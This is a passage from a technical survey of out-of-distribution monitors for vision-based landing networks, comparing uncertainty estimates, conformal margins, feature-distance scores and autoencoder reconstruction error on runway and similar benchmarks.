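In a real network these matrices are far too large to store. The one in Sharma and colleagues' aircraft test had 11.2 million weights, so *F*ᴅ would have about 125 trillion entries. However, a few directions account for most of *F*ᴅ, and SCOD keeps only the *k* most important, the eigenvectors *uⱼ* with the largest eigenvalues λ*ⱼ*. If *F*(*x*) = *LL*ᵀ, the score becomes

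ε²‖*L*‖² − ε² Σ*ⱼ* [λ*ⱼ*/(λ*ⱼ* + 1/(2*M*ε²))] ‖*L*ᵀ*uⱼ*‖²

where Σ*ⱼ* now denotes a sum over the *k* directions. The formula takes the answer's total sensitivity to the weights and subtracts the part that lies in directions the training data determined. Leaving out the minor directions subtracts too little, so the approximation can only raise the score and errs towards an alarm.

SCOD finds the important directions by matrix sketching. It multiplies each training image's contribution by small random matrices and adds up the results in one pass, without building *F*ᴅ. For the aircraft network, this took less than 30 minutes for 30,000 images, and the monitor kept seven directions.

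### The taxiing test

That network, which Boeing developed, uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline. Sharma and colleagues trained it on images from the X-Plane simulator, all showing clear weather at nine in the morning. The out-of-distribution images showed cloudy weather, afternoons and evenings.

| Method | AUROC | Time per image |
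|---|---|---|
| SCOD, whole network | 0.995 | 18.1 ms |
| SCOD, last layers only | 1.000 | 7.3 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 30.8 ms |
| Local Ensembles, an earlier curvature method | 0.842 | 13.9 ms |

SCOD performed nearly as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the computation, and did just as well when it used only the last layers. But the test varied only the weather and time of day, and kept the airport the same. Long shadows and an overcast sky change almost the whole image, so simple limits on brightness and saturation might also have separated many of these images.

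In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used clear images from the whole day and counted an image as OOD only if the network's error on it was large. SCOD again scored about as well as the ensemble. This is stronger evidence than the table for a monitor meant to prevent bad answers, since the differences between morning and afternoon were subtle. But shadows were still the main thing that changed.

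Their other tests give reason to doubt that these near-perfect scores would carry over to another kind of change. On a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.788 and SCOD's was 0.909. On a network that classifies photographs, the best layers for SCOD depended on the choice of OOD images. Early layers tend to respond to generic patterns and late ones to features specific to the task. It isn't obvious which would respond more to a new airport, so developers would have to use images from airports outside the training set to choose the layers.

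### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. It runs the same image through the network several times and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty, much as an ensemble would, but with only one set of weights to train and store.

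The test closest to landing gave poor results. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, studied a drone that looks for a safe place to land in a city. A network labels each pixel of an aerial image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the system proposes landing spots away from roads, cars and buildings. A monitor then rechecks each spot at full resolution. An alarm counts as correct if the spot is unsafe, whether or not the scene is unfamiliar.

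Without dropout, the monitor rejected 81.6% of the unsafe spots (its recall), with a precision of 0.813. Adding ten dropout runs per spot left recall unchanged and lowered precision to 0.810. In artificial fog, recall was 65.7% with and without dropout. Dropout increased the monitor's running time on undisturbed images from 2.1 to 34.5 seconds per image. Across all the tests with dropout, the running time ranged from about 24 to 47 seconds.

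Guerin and colleagues point out that their network had only two dropout layers, whereas the theory behind the method assumes one after every layer. Their result is therefore weak evidence against dropout in general, but it suggests that adding the method to a network not designed for it may achieve little. There is also little time to run the method during an approach. The Daedalean camera takes six pictures a second, so running the network ten times per picture would leave less than 17 milliseconds for each run.

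### Calibrated corner positions

More recent work on runways has focused on making uncertainty estimates accurate under normal conditions. An estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a network draws a 95% ellipse around each predicted corner, 95% of the true corners should lie inside their ellipses. Very large ellipses could meet this standard without being useful, so Valentin and colleagues also measure their size.

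*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, published in July 2026 by a group mainly from Airbus, adds such ellipses to an already trained landing network of the YOLO-Pose family. These networks find objects and their keypoints, such as runway corners, in a single pass. The group attaches small extra branches that output a two-by-two covariance matrix for each corner. The original weights stay fixed, so the corner predictions don't change, which matters if engineers have already validated the network. The group trains the branches with a two-dimensional version of the loss described above, and gives small objects extra weight so that the estimates are as well calibrated for distant runways as for near ones. In tests on everyday photographs of people, the branches added 4% to 16% to the computation.

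The covariances are usually too small at first, because errors on training images tend to be smaller than errors in service. A second step corrects this with separate calibration images chosen to represent the intended operating conditions. For each type of corner, software finds one factor τ and multiplies every covariance by τ². If errors on the calibration images are twice as large as predicted, τ is 2 and every ellipse doubles in width.

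On the Airbus landing images, the ellipses then contained close to the stated share of corners at all runway sizes. The uncertainty estimates for the resulting aircraft position were less accurate. Software calculates them with a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate at long range, and the calculation leaves out errors in the camera's calibration.

The uncertainty estimate failed on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport. The fog differed from the training data, and the network made errors in several frames, but the covariances did not consistently grow. The developers attribute this to the design of the branches, which learn the size of errors on images like those in the training set and do not measure epistemic uncertainty. They recommend a separate means of detecting OOD images. The example concerns weather, but the explanation would apply equally to an unfamiliar airport.

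An uncertainty estimate that is too small can cause a large position error, because the navigation filter gives more weight to measurements with a small variance. Suppose the other sensors place the aircraft on the centreline, with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the camera wrongly places it 20 m to the left. If the camera's stated standard deviation is 20 m, a weighted average puts the aircraft 4 m to the left. If it is 2 m, the average puts the aircraft about 19 m to the left.

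### Boxes with a coverage guarantee

Unlike calibration, conformal prediction provides a guarantee that requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to the runway's bounding box, aiming to enlarge the predicted box just enough that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability.

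The method needs calibration images with known runway positions. For each image, software measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted box on each of the four sides. It then sorts the distances for each side and picks a high value as that side's margin. For a 70% guarantee, each side's margin may be too small in 7.5% of cases, which keeps the chance that any of the four is too small to at most 30%. With 99 calibration images, each margin is the 93rd smallest distance for that side.

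Zouzou and her co-authors applied this to two YOLO detectors on LARD, with the margin either in pixels or as a percentage of the box. The target coverage was 70%, and the measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%. The excess probably comes from the rule for combining the four sides, which allows for the worst case. The pixel margins for one detector averaged 6 to 12 pixels per side. Before the margins were added, both detectors had excellent overlap scores, but hardly any of their boxes contained the whole runway.

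A 70% guarantee is far too weak for a landing, since it allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A stricter target would require larger boxes, which make the corners harder to locate precisely.

### Exchangeability and the next airport

The guarantee requires only that the calibration images and the new image be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. When the new image's distance is ranked with the 99 others, it is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 93 smallest is 93%. The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor or badly trained.

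A new airport can break this assumption. If a wide shoulder or an unusual surface makes the detector misplace one side, it will probably do so in most images from that airport. Nearly all the distances there may then rank at the top of the list, in which case most of the boxes will fail. Zouzou and her co-authors note that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use. Their figures come from a fifth of LARD's test images. If the calibration images came from the rest of that set, as this split suggests, many runways probably appeared in both parts, and the measured coverage would not apply to an airport that appeared in neither.

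One remedy is to choose calibration airports at random from all those the aircraft might visit and take one image from each. An image from another airport chosen the same way would then be exchangeable with the calibration images. With the same four-sided rule, however, a 70% guarantee requires at least 13 airports and a 99% guarantee at least 399, more than the 260 in LARD 2.0. The 40 airports in the original LARD test set could support a guarantee of about 90% at most. The calibration airports would also have to be a fair sample of those the aircraft might visit, whereas LARD 2.0 consists of busy airports.

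Even then, the guarantee is an average over airports. Suppose the boxes contain the runway in 98% of images at nine airports and in 68% at a tenth. With equal numbers of images from each airport, overall coverage is 95%, so a 95% guarantee holds even though the system is unsafe at one of the ten airports. The calibrated ellipses have the same problem if engineers check them only on pooled images.

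The conformal margins can't warn of an unfamiliar airport either, because once engineers have fixed them, the detector's box grows by the same number of pixels, or the same percentage, at every airport. A monitor has to use another measure that changes with the scene, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. Zouzou and her co-authors suggest combining the two methods, which would make the margins vary with the ensemble's estimate, but an error shared by all the ensemble's members would still leave the margins too small.

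## Distance from training images in feature space

Uncertainty estimates can miss an unfamiliar airport, so a monitor can instead measure how far a new image is from the training images. It compares feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before producing its answer. Comparing pixels would not work because a slight turn of the aircraft changes almost all of them.

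### Turning an image into a vector

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a stack of small maps called channels, each of which responds to one pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or part of an object in the later ones. Averaging a channel over all positions gives one number, and these numbers form the layer's feature vector. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 channels, so each image becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Averaging removes positions, so the vector changes little when the runway moves across the frame.

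After training, engineers fix the network's weights, run every training image through the network once, and store the resulting feature vectors or a summary of them. The landing network already computes a feature vector for each new image in flight, so the monitor only has to compare that vector with the stored data.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues apply to four image statistics, works the same way on features. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed this use in 2018. For a network with a single class, the calculation has three steps:

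1. Average the training vectors *z* to obtain their mean μ.
2. Average (*z* − μ)(*z* − μ)ᵀ over the training vectors to obtain the covariance matrix *C*.
3. For a new vector *z*, calculate *d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*z* − μ) and use it as the novelty score.

For two uncorrelated features with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance is *d*² = *x*²/4 + *y*²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of images like the training images have a squared distance below 9.21, so a monitor with that threshold accepts the first point and rejects the second. A new airport therefore stands out most in features that varied little during training. In this example, the first feature might respond to the runway's apparent size, which varies on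 every approach, and the second to a paved shoulder that no training airport had.

With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix *C* has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The 6,410 images that Dario and colleagues trained on show only 22 runways, whose averages differ from one another in at most 21 independent directions. In every other direction, *C* reflects only the variation between images of the same runway, which can be small. A new runway will probably differ from the old ones in some of these directions, so it may get a high score even if it looks ordinary. Engineers often blend *C* with a multiple of the identity matrix to keep the inverse stable, but this adds no information about how other runways differ.

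Real features are often far from Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two strong image classifiers at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The monitor accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images with the better classifier and 31.3% with the other. They traced such differences to the length of the feature vectors, which varied much more than it would under a Gaussian distribution. Images with short vectors passed as familiar, including some in a single flat colour. Dividing every vector by its own length before the calculation consistently improved detection across 44 models. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (2025) generalises this step with a parameter that has to be tuned.

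Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, likewise found that performance varied with the pretraining data and with later fine-tuning. Engineers who retrain a landing network therefore need to test its monitor again.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores every training vector and makes no assumption about their overall shape. Its novelty score is the distance from the new vector to the *k*-th closest training vector. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths:

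distance = 1 − (*z* · *z*′)/(‖*z*‖‖*z*′‖)

Other versions use the ordinary straight-line distance, or average the distances to all *k* neighbours.

Storing 6,410 vectors of 2,048 numbers takes about 53 megabytes at four bytes per number, which is manageable. But the store grows with the training set, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that updating it requires maintaining a searchable index.

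Repeated pictures of the same runway make the threshold hard to set. Dario and colleagues' training set has an average of 291 images per runway. With *k* = 10, all ten neighbours of another picture of a training runway may show that same runway. A threshold fitted to such pictures would be so tight that the monitor might reject almost every unseen runway, even one among familiar mown fields. Engineers can avoid this by leaving out one runway at a time and measuring the distance from its images to those of the other 21. Dario and colleagues took a similar precaution when training the detector by putting all images of each runway in either the training set or the validation set.

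### Virtual-logit matching

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines a feature distance with the network's own confidence. Wang, Li, Feng and Zhang proposed it in 2022 for classifiers, which output a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It has five steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to a point where all the logits are zero.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the training vectors' spread.
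3. For each image, remove the part of the vector that lies in those directions. The length of the remainder is the residual *r*.
4. Divide the average of the largest logit over the training images by the average residual to obtain a scale factor α.
5. For a new image with logits *lⱼ*, calculate the score *e*^(α*r*) / (*e*^(α*r*) + Σ*ⱼ* *e*^(*lⱼ*)).

The product α*r* acts as the logit of an extra class, "none of these", and the score is the probability of that class.

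In the example with two features, the first direction accounts for most of the spread, so the point (2, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0, 2) has a residual of 2. If the average logit is 4 and the average residual is 0.4, α is 10. For a logit of 4, the score is 0.02 at (2, 0) and almost exactly 1 at (0, 2). When the network is confident, the score can stay low despite a moderate residual. With *r* = 0.6, which is one and a half times the average, and a logit of 8, the score is only 0.12.

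### Boxes around correct detections

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced a monitor that needs only comparisons with stored limits. Dario and colleagues built one for YOLOv5-n, a small detector that they had fine-tuned on LARD:

1. Run the training images through the detector and record the values in its last layer, the logits, for each predicted bounding box.
2. Keep only the logits of correct detections.
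3. Group them into clusters of similar vectors.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every logit. These limits define a box in feature space, which has nothing to do with the bounding box in the image.
5. In flight, reject a detection whose logits fall outside all the boxes.

Suppose the correct detections form two clusters, each enclosed in a box. In the first box, the first value runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. In the other, they run from 6 to 8 and from 4 to 5. A new detection at (2, 0.5) is inside the first box. One at (4.5, 2.5) is outside both, although a single box around all the data would accept it. A detection at (3.1, 0.5) is also outside both, but only by 0.1, and the original method treats the two rejections alike.

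Yahiaoui and colleagues replace this yes-or-no answer with a count of how many of a box's limits the vector breaks, taking the lowest count across all boxes. The near miss scores 1 and the point between the clusters scores 2. They also monitor several convolutional layers, recording each channel's minimum and maximum values and the share of positions where it is active.

The runway detector's output boxes can hold very little information about a place. For each predicted bounding box, YOLOv5 outputs four numbers for position and size, one for the presence of an object and one per class, which makes six when "runway" is the only class. An airport surrounded by sea could produce six normal numbers. The box monitor would accept a correct detection with normal logits, as the aircraft needs, but it would also accept a wrong one. Dario and colleagues class it as an OMS monitor because an odd internal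 value may come from an unusual image or from a misreading of an ordinary one. The monitor caught about a fifth of the detector's errors on unseen runways.

### From many classes to one

Most of these methods were developed for classifiers with many classes. Kimin Lee and colleagues calculate a separate mean for each class, with a shared covariance, and use the distance to the nearest mean. A runway detector has only one class, so it has only one mean. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. With one class, the two Gaussians are identical, so the score is zero for every image. The usual baseline for classifiers, the highest softmax probability, is always 1 for a single class because softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so it can't identify unfamiliar images unless the detector has a separate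 background class.

A monitor for an object detector also needs features that belong to a particular detection. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) could not find any in YOLOv8, a relative of the detectors common in landing research, so they could test only scores based on its outputs. A monitor that scores detections also overlooks whatever the detector misses, as the Daedalean monitor does. Montoya and colleagues found that 59% of the images in one standard unfamiliar set had no detections, so the published AUROC figures described only the rest.

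Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested feature scores on two versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. One version was trained on everyday photographs and the other on driving scenes. The unfamiliar images came from the photo collection MS-COCO and contained none of the trained classes. Their score, PLUM, is a Mahalanobis distance with changes to the layer and the comparison group. SAFE, a competing method, trains a small extra network on the detector's features.

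| Score | AUROC, everyday photographs | AUROC, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.580 | 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.847 | 0.901 |
| ViM | 0.746 | 0.904 |
| SAFE | 0.786 | 0.920 |
| PLUM | 0.915 | 0.951 |

This table is the wrong basis for choosing an airport monitor, because the task was to decide whether a detected object belongs to a known class. Runways are a known class, even at a new airport, so a monitor with a perfect score would accept every new airport.

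In a further test, Lee and colleagues took the familiar objects from MS-COCO too, so that familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same source of images. PLUM's AUROC changed by less than 0.01, but SAFE's fell by 0.28, so SAFE had relied heavily on differences between the image collections. That reliance is a fault in a detector of unknown objects, but a monitor for unfamiliar airports needs some sensitivity to the scene. However, SAFE may have been responding to photographic style, which would not help such a monitor.

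### Early and late layers

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well each layer of a small image classifier separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Early layers did well on blur, noise and similar corruptions, later layers tended to be best for new kinds of object, and no layer was best for everything. Choosing the best layer for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.912 to 0.960 on images very different from the training images and from 0.876 to 0.903 on similar ones, but this choice relied on knowing which test images were unfamiliar. When they combined all the layers without that knowledge, the results were worse than using the output alone.

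Lee and colleagues found a sharper pattern in Faster R-CNN. On everyday photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.868 at the earliest stage they tested to 0.930 at the last stage of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the network. It then fell to 0.823 in the next component, which serves only the detection task, and to 0.602 in the layer after that. They argue that layers built only for the known classes don't need to keep information about anything else.

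The same reasoning applies to a landing network, whose last layers need the runway's position but not the colour of the surrounding land, so the end of the backbone is a sensible first choice. But neither experiment tested a change of location, so engineers would still have to compare layers on airports left out of training, as they would for SCOD.

### Whole frame or runway crop

A feature vector averaged over the whole frame mostly describes sky and terrain, while one averaged over the runway's bounding box describes the surface, markings and edges. In Cappi and colleagues' terms, the box contains the primary concepts, while much of the frame is tertiary. A monitor that uses the whole frame would detect the sea around a reclaimed airport even if the runway itself were standard. One that uses only the box would probably miss the sea but could detect an unusual shoulder or faded markings,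 which are more likely to cause errors in the landing network.

The separation is incomplete because each feature in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the cropped features still carry some information about the surroundings. Lee and colleagues tested for this by placing boxes on empty background. On most of their test sets, PLUM barely distinguished which collection the background came from, with AUROCs within 0.06 of chance, but on one set the AUROC reached 0.735.

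A crop also depends on how accurately the detector places its box. When Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes at random, leaving an average overlap of 0.64 with the originals, PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.006. The AUROC of the standard Mahalanobis score, which uses later layers that depend on the layout inside the box, fell by between 0.08 and 0.16. PLUM's robustness matters because a detector may well place its boxes less accurately at an unfamiliar airport.

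### Comparing runways of the same size

Within the approach cone that Dario and colleagues use, the near end of the runway appears almost 40 times wider at the closest point than at the farthest. Features change with apparent size, so a monitor with one threshold may respond more to distance from the runway than to the airport.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with small and large boxes in equal numbers. Familiar small boxes have an average novelty score of 10 and familiar large ones an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In each size group, unfamiliar boxes score 2 points higher. Ranking all the boxes together gives an AUROC of 0.71, because familiar small boxes score higher than unfamiliar large ones. Ranking each box only against boxes of its own size gives 0.92.

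PLUM ranks boxes separately within four size groups, and it ranks boxes that touch the image border on their own. On driving scenes, a single threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar boxes rejected between 0% and 36.6%, depending on the group. With separate rankings, the range narrowed to between 2.6% and 5.8%. On everyday photographs, changing only the layer raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 0.157, and changing only the ranking raised it by 0.065, but changing both raised it by 0.345.

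A landing monitor could use distance groups in the same way. Bougacha and colleagues already divide the LARD 2.0 approach into three segments, partly to measure how detectors perform as the runway grows in the image. Runways that touch the image border, as they do close to the ground, would need their own group.

Separate rankings can also correct an inflated score. On driving scenes with a second detector, Deformable DETR, they lowered the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. In the single ranking, touching the image border had counted as a sign of novelty, and about a third of the unfamiliar objects touched it, compared with 2.7% of the familiar ones. A test of airport monitors would have the same flaw if its images of new airports were taken from closer to the runway than its images of familiar ones.

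### One Gaussian or one per airport

Airports can serve as the missing classes. Suppose a feature has a mean of −3 at one training airport and 3 at another, with a variance of 0.25 at each. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.25. For one feature, the 99% limit on the squared distance is 6.63. The table compares two new airports. The distances to the nearest training images, in the last column, are invented.

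| New airport's feature | Squared distance, one Gaussian | Squared distance, nearest airport's Gaussian | Distance to nearest training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 2.2 | 9 | 0.5 |

The single Gaussian accepts both airports, including the one at 0, where there is no training data, while separate Gaussians reject both. Each separate Gaussian's variance covers only changes of viewpoint at one airport, so nearly any new airport gets a large distance, and the monitor in effect only checks from the pixels whether the airport is one from the training set. A nearest-neighbour monitor with a threshold of 1 would accept the airport at 4.5 and reject the one at 0.

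Even that result could be wrong. If the feature measures how pale the ground is, the landing network may work normally at an airport where the ground is halfway between dark and pale.

Separate Gaussians also need more data. An average of 291 images per runway is far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, so the airports would have to share one matrix. A Gaussian mixture is a compromise that groups the images by appearance, and a statistical criterion can set the number of groups. Images of two similar airports could share a group, and images of one airport could fall into two groups if it looks different in winter.

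### The landing network or a general vision model

Training pushes a landing network to discard image details that do not help it find the runway. A monitor that uses the network's features may therefore miss the differences that make an airport unfamiliar. A separate general-purpose model, trained on a large and varied collection of images, is not pushed to discard those details.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four families of these models on whole frames from road cameras. One family was CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. The researchers fitted Gaussian mixtures and other density models to the features of German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, then tested the resulting monitor on street scenes from India.

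With thresholds set to accept 95% of the German validation images, the CLIP monitors accepted essentially none of the Indian ones. The weakest of the models reported in detail accepted 26%. Cityscapes uses different cities for training and validation, so the German validation images also showed unseen places. The task therefore resembles distinguishing a new airport among mown fields from one on reclaimed land. But the Indian scenes also differed in their cameras, vehicles and weather, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of place.

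They also compared general models with a nearest-neighbour score on the features of a driving network, though not on the Indian scenes. The driving network's AUROC was 0.68 for unexpected objects on the road and 0.57 for dense artificial fog. A CLIP model with the same ResNet-50 design, scored with a Gaussian mixture, reached 0.90 and 0.85. The scoring methods differed too, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

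A general model requires a second network on board, with its own computing time and its own case for certification. It also contains no information about what the landing network can handle. Even so, novelty was somewhat related to error in Keser and colleagues' tests. When they ran a driving network trained on German streets on the Indian images, its average overlap with the correct labels was 43.6% overall and 49.4% on the quarter of the images most similar to the German ones.

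Images collected in service could help set the boundary. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson (2024) developed a method for satellite imagery that needs a trained model, data familiar to it and a batch of unlabelled images from elsewhere. The method uses the model's internal features to sort the batch into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar images, then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The sorting was close to the best possible in 13 of 17 tests. An operator could try the same with recordings of approaches to new airports, without labelling any runways.

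General features may also be too sensitive to place. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) used such features to find unusual events in surveillance video. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores had AUROCs of 0.707 and 0.704 when the normal and test footage came from the same dataset. With footage from different datasets, they fell to 0.505 and 0.497, no better than chance. The study concludes that the features describe how a particular scene looks. A monitor built on them should readily flag a new airport, but it may also flag the airport among mown fields.

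## Reconstruction error and generative models

A feature monitor borrows its features from a network built for another task. Engineers can instead train a network only to copy the training images. An autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The bottleneck has room only for patterns that recur in the training images, so the autoencoder should rebuild an image with other patterns badly. The usual novelty score is the mean squared difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂* over all *K* pixels:

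score = (1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* (*xₖ* − *x̂ₖ*)²

### A second lane in the road

The idea appears in Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, a paper from the early 1990s about a network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through a much smaller layer of hidden units, and output a steering direction. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one per pixel, and trained the network to reproduce the image as well as steer. Training took about three minutes of human driving. When the network was trained on a single-lane road, its hidden units learned to encode the position of that road's edges and could not encode a second lane well.

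His score was 1 minus the correlation between the original and rebuilt images. He preferred correlation to squared difference because the brightness and contrast of the two images could vary even on a familiar road.

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. He measured steering error as the difference between the curve the network output and the curve a person chose. Reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92, but this figure comes from one short drive, and much of the agreement may reflect the change from one lane to two. The system also used the score to slow the vehicle down and to choose between networks trained for different roads.

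A second lane resembles a new airport more closely than most test material does, because the scene still contains a road but with a different layout. However, the steering network failed there, so the test doesn't show how the score behaves in a new place where the network still works.

Pomerleau's network rebuilt the image from the same hidden units it used for steering. Because the reconstruction score depends on the network's internal values, the method is an OMS monitor under Dario and colleagues' definitions. Pomerleau was concerned that copying irrelevant detail might overload the shared units. He suggested using separate units for reconstruction, but did not know whether the score would then still predict steering errors. The same doubt applies to any monitor with a separate autoencoder.

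### Hallways, streets and handwritten digits

Richter and Roy (2017) used a separate autoencoder on a robot that steered by camera, as reported in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. When the reconstruction error was high, the robot switched from its neural network to a cautious, conventional behaviour. In familiar types of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes the robot as a model race car in a hallway, with a threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on training images. It adds that Richter and Roy expected a pixel-by-pixel error to work less well where the training images varied more.

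Chen and her co-authors trained an autoencoder on street images from a collection of over 45,000 taken in Mountain View, California, and used images from an indoor track for model cars as the unfamiliar set. With squared error, the autoencoder produced blurry reconstructions of both sets, and their scores overlapped.

They then ran each image through the steering network, extracted a map of the pixels that contributed most to its output, and trained the autoencoder on those maps. They also replaced squared error with structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for a perfect match. With both changes, familiar images scored about 0.7 on average and unfamiliar ones almost 0, and the monitor rejected all 500 images of the indoor track.

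A Californian street differs from an indoor track much more than two airports differ from each other. The maps would still suit a landing monitor, because they should leave out the vegetation and buildings that a good landing network ignores. But the monitor could miss an error, because when a paved shoulder misleads the network, the map may still show one clean line, much like the maps from training.

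An autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar content well. Richter and Roy had shown that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rejects letters. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, repeated the test but left three of the ten digits out of the training set. The plain autoencoder missed many of these, since their strokes look much like those of the other digits. Their remedy runs the monitored network on both the original image and its reconstruction and compares the outputs. It detected all the novel images in their experiment. An equivalent for landing would measure how far the corners move between the two images, which would require running the landing network twice per image.

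### A smooth desert and a familiar wood

For airports, the most important failure comes from image complexity. An autoencoder usually reproduces broad areas of light and dark but loses fine detail. Woodland has a lot of fine detail, so its squared error stays high even if half the training airports are surrounded by woods. A desert airfield has little detail to lose, so its error can be low. The patches below are invented and have four pixels each, with values from 0 to 255.

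| | Familiar wooded patch | Unfamiliar desert patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 60, 100, 50, 90 | 180, 182, 181, 179 |
| Rebuilt pixels | 70, 85, 65, 80 | 174, 175, 175, 174 |
| Mean squared error | 162.5 | 36.5 |
| 1 − correlation | 0.003 | 0.106 |
| Structural similarity | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The autoencoder reconstructs the desert too dark, but its squared error there is still less than a quarter of its error on the wood, so any error threshold that accepts the wood also accepts the desert.

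Structural similarity gives the same wrong order. Its formula for one window is

(2μ₁μ₂ + *a*)(2*c* + *b*) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *a*)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *b*)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, *v*₁ and *v*₂ their variances and *c* their covariance. The constants *a* and *b* prevent division by zero, and *b* is usually 58.5 on this scale. The desert patch has a variance of only 1.25, so *b* dominates the second factor and pushes the result towards 1.

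Pomerleau's correlation is the only one of the three measures that ranks the desert as more novel, because it divides by each image's contrast. This also makes it unreliable on low-contrast images, where camera noise makes up much of the variation, so a training airport in haze could score as novel as the desert.

The runway hardly affects any of these scores when the monitor reconstructs the whole frame. A runway 45 m wide seen from 5 km spans about half a degree. If the camera covers 60 degrees and the autoencoder works on images 64 pixels wide, the runway is about half a pixel across. Cropping to the landing network's bounding box would help, but only if the network has found the runway.

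### Distance in the compressed space

An unfamiliar image can also have a low error because the decoder can reconstruct images unlike any in its training data. Suppose every training image is a point (*t*, *t*) on a diagonal line, with *t* between 1 and 3, and the bottleneck stores only *t*. The point (2, 3) is off the line, so the autoencoder reconstructs it as (2.5, 2.5), with an error. But it reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly, although that point is far from all the training data. If *t* stands for the brightness of the ground, an airport with much paler ground could go undetected.

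Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found such cases among handwritten digits. After training on zeros alone, their autoencoder rebuilt some other digits with less error than 48% or more of the test zeros. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between the new image's compressed numbers and those of the training images:

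novelty = α × distance + β × reconstruction error

The weights α and β put the two terms on a similar scale. If *t* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, the point (10, 10) is 16 standard deviations from the mean, so the combined score rejects it.

They trained separate autoencoders for each digit, so each had a single familiar class, as a runway monitor does. The combined score usually helped, though not always:

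| Familiar digit | Bottleneck size | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

The two rows for the digit 2 show the effect of a larger bottleneck. With 64 numbers in the bottleneck, the autoencoder could rebuild other digits too, so the error was much less useful for detecting them. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

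According to *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), a small bottleneck may lack the capacity to reconstruct large, varied sets of familiar images. Approach images vary widely in the runway's apparent size and the aircraft's attitude. A bottleneck large enough to encode this variation might also encode a new airport well. Results on 28-by-28-pixel digits offer little help in choosing a bottleneck size for approach images.

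### Variational autoencoders

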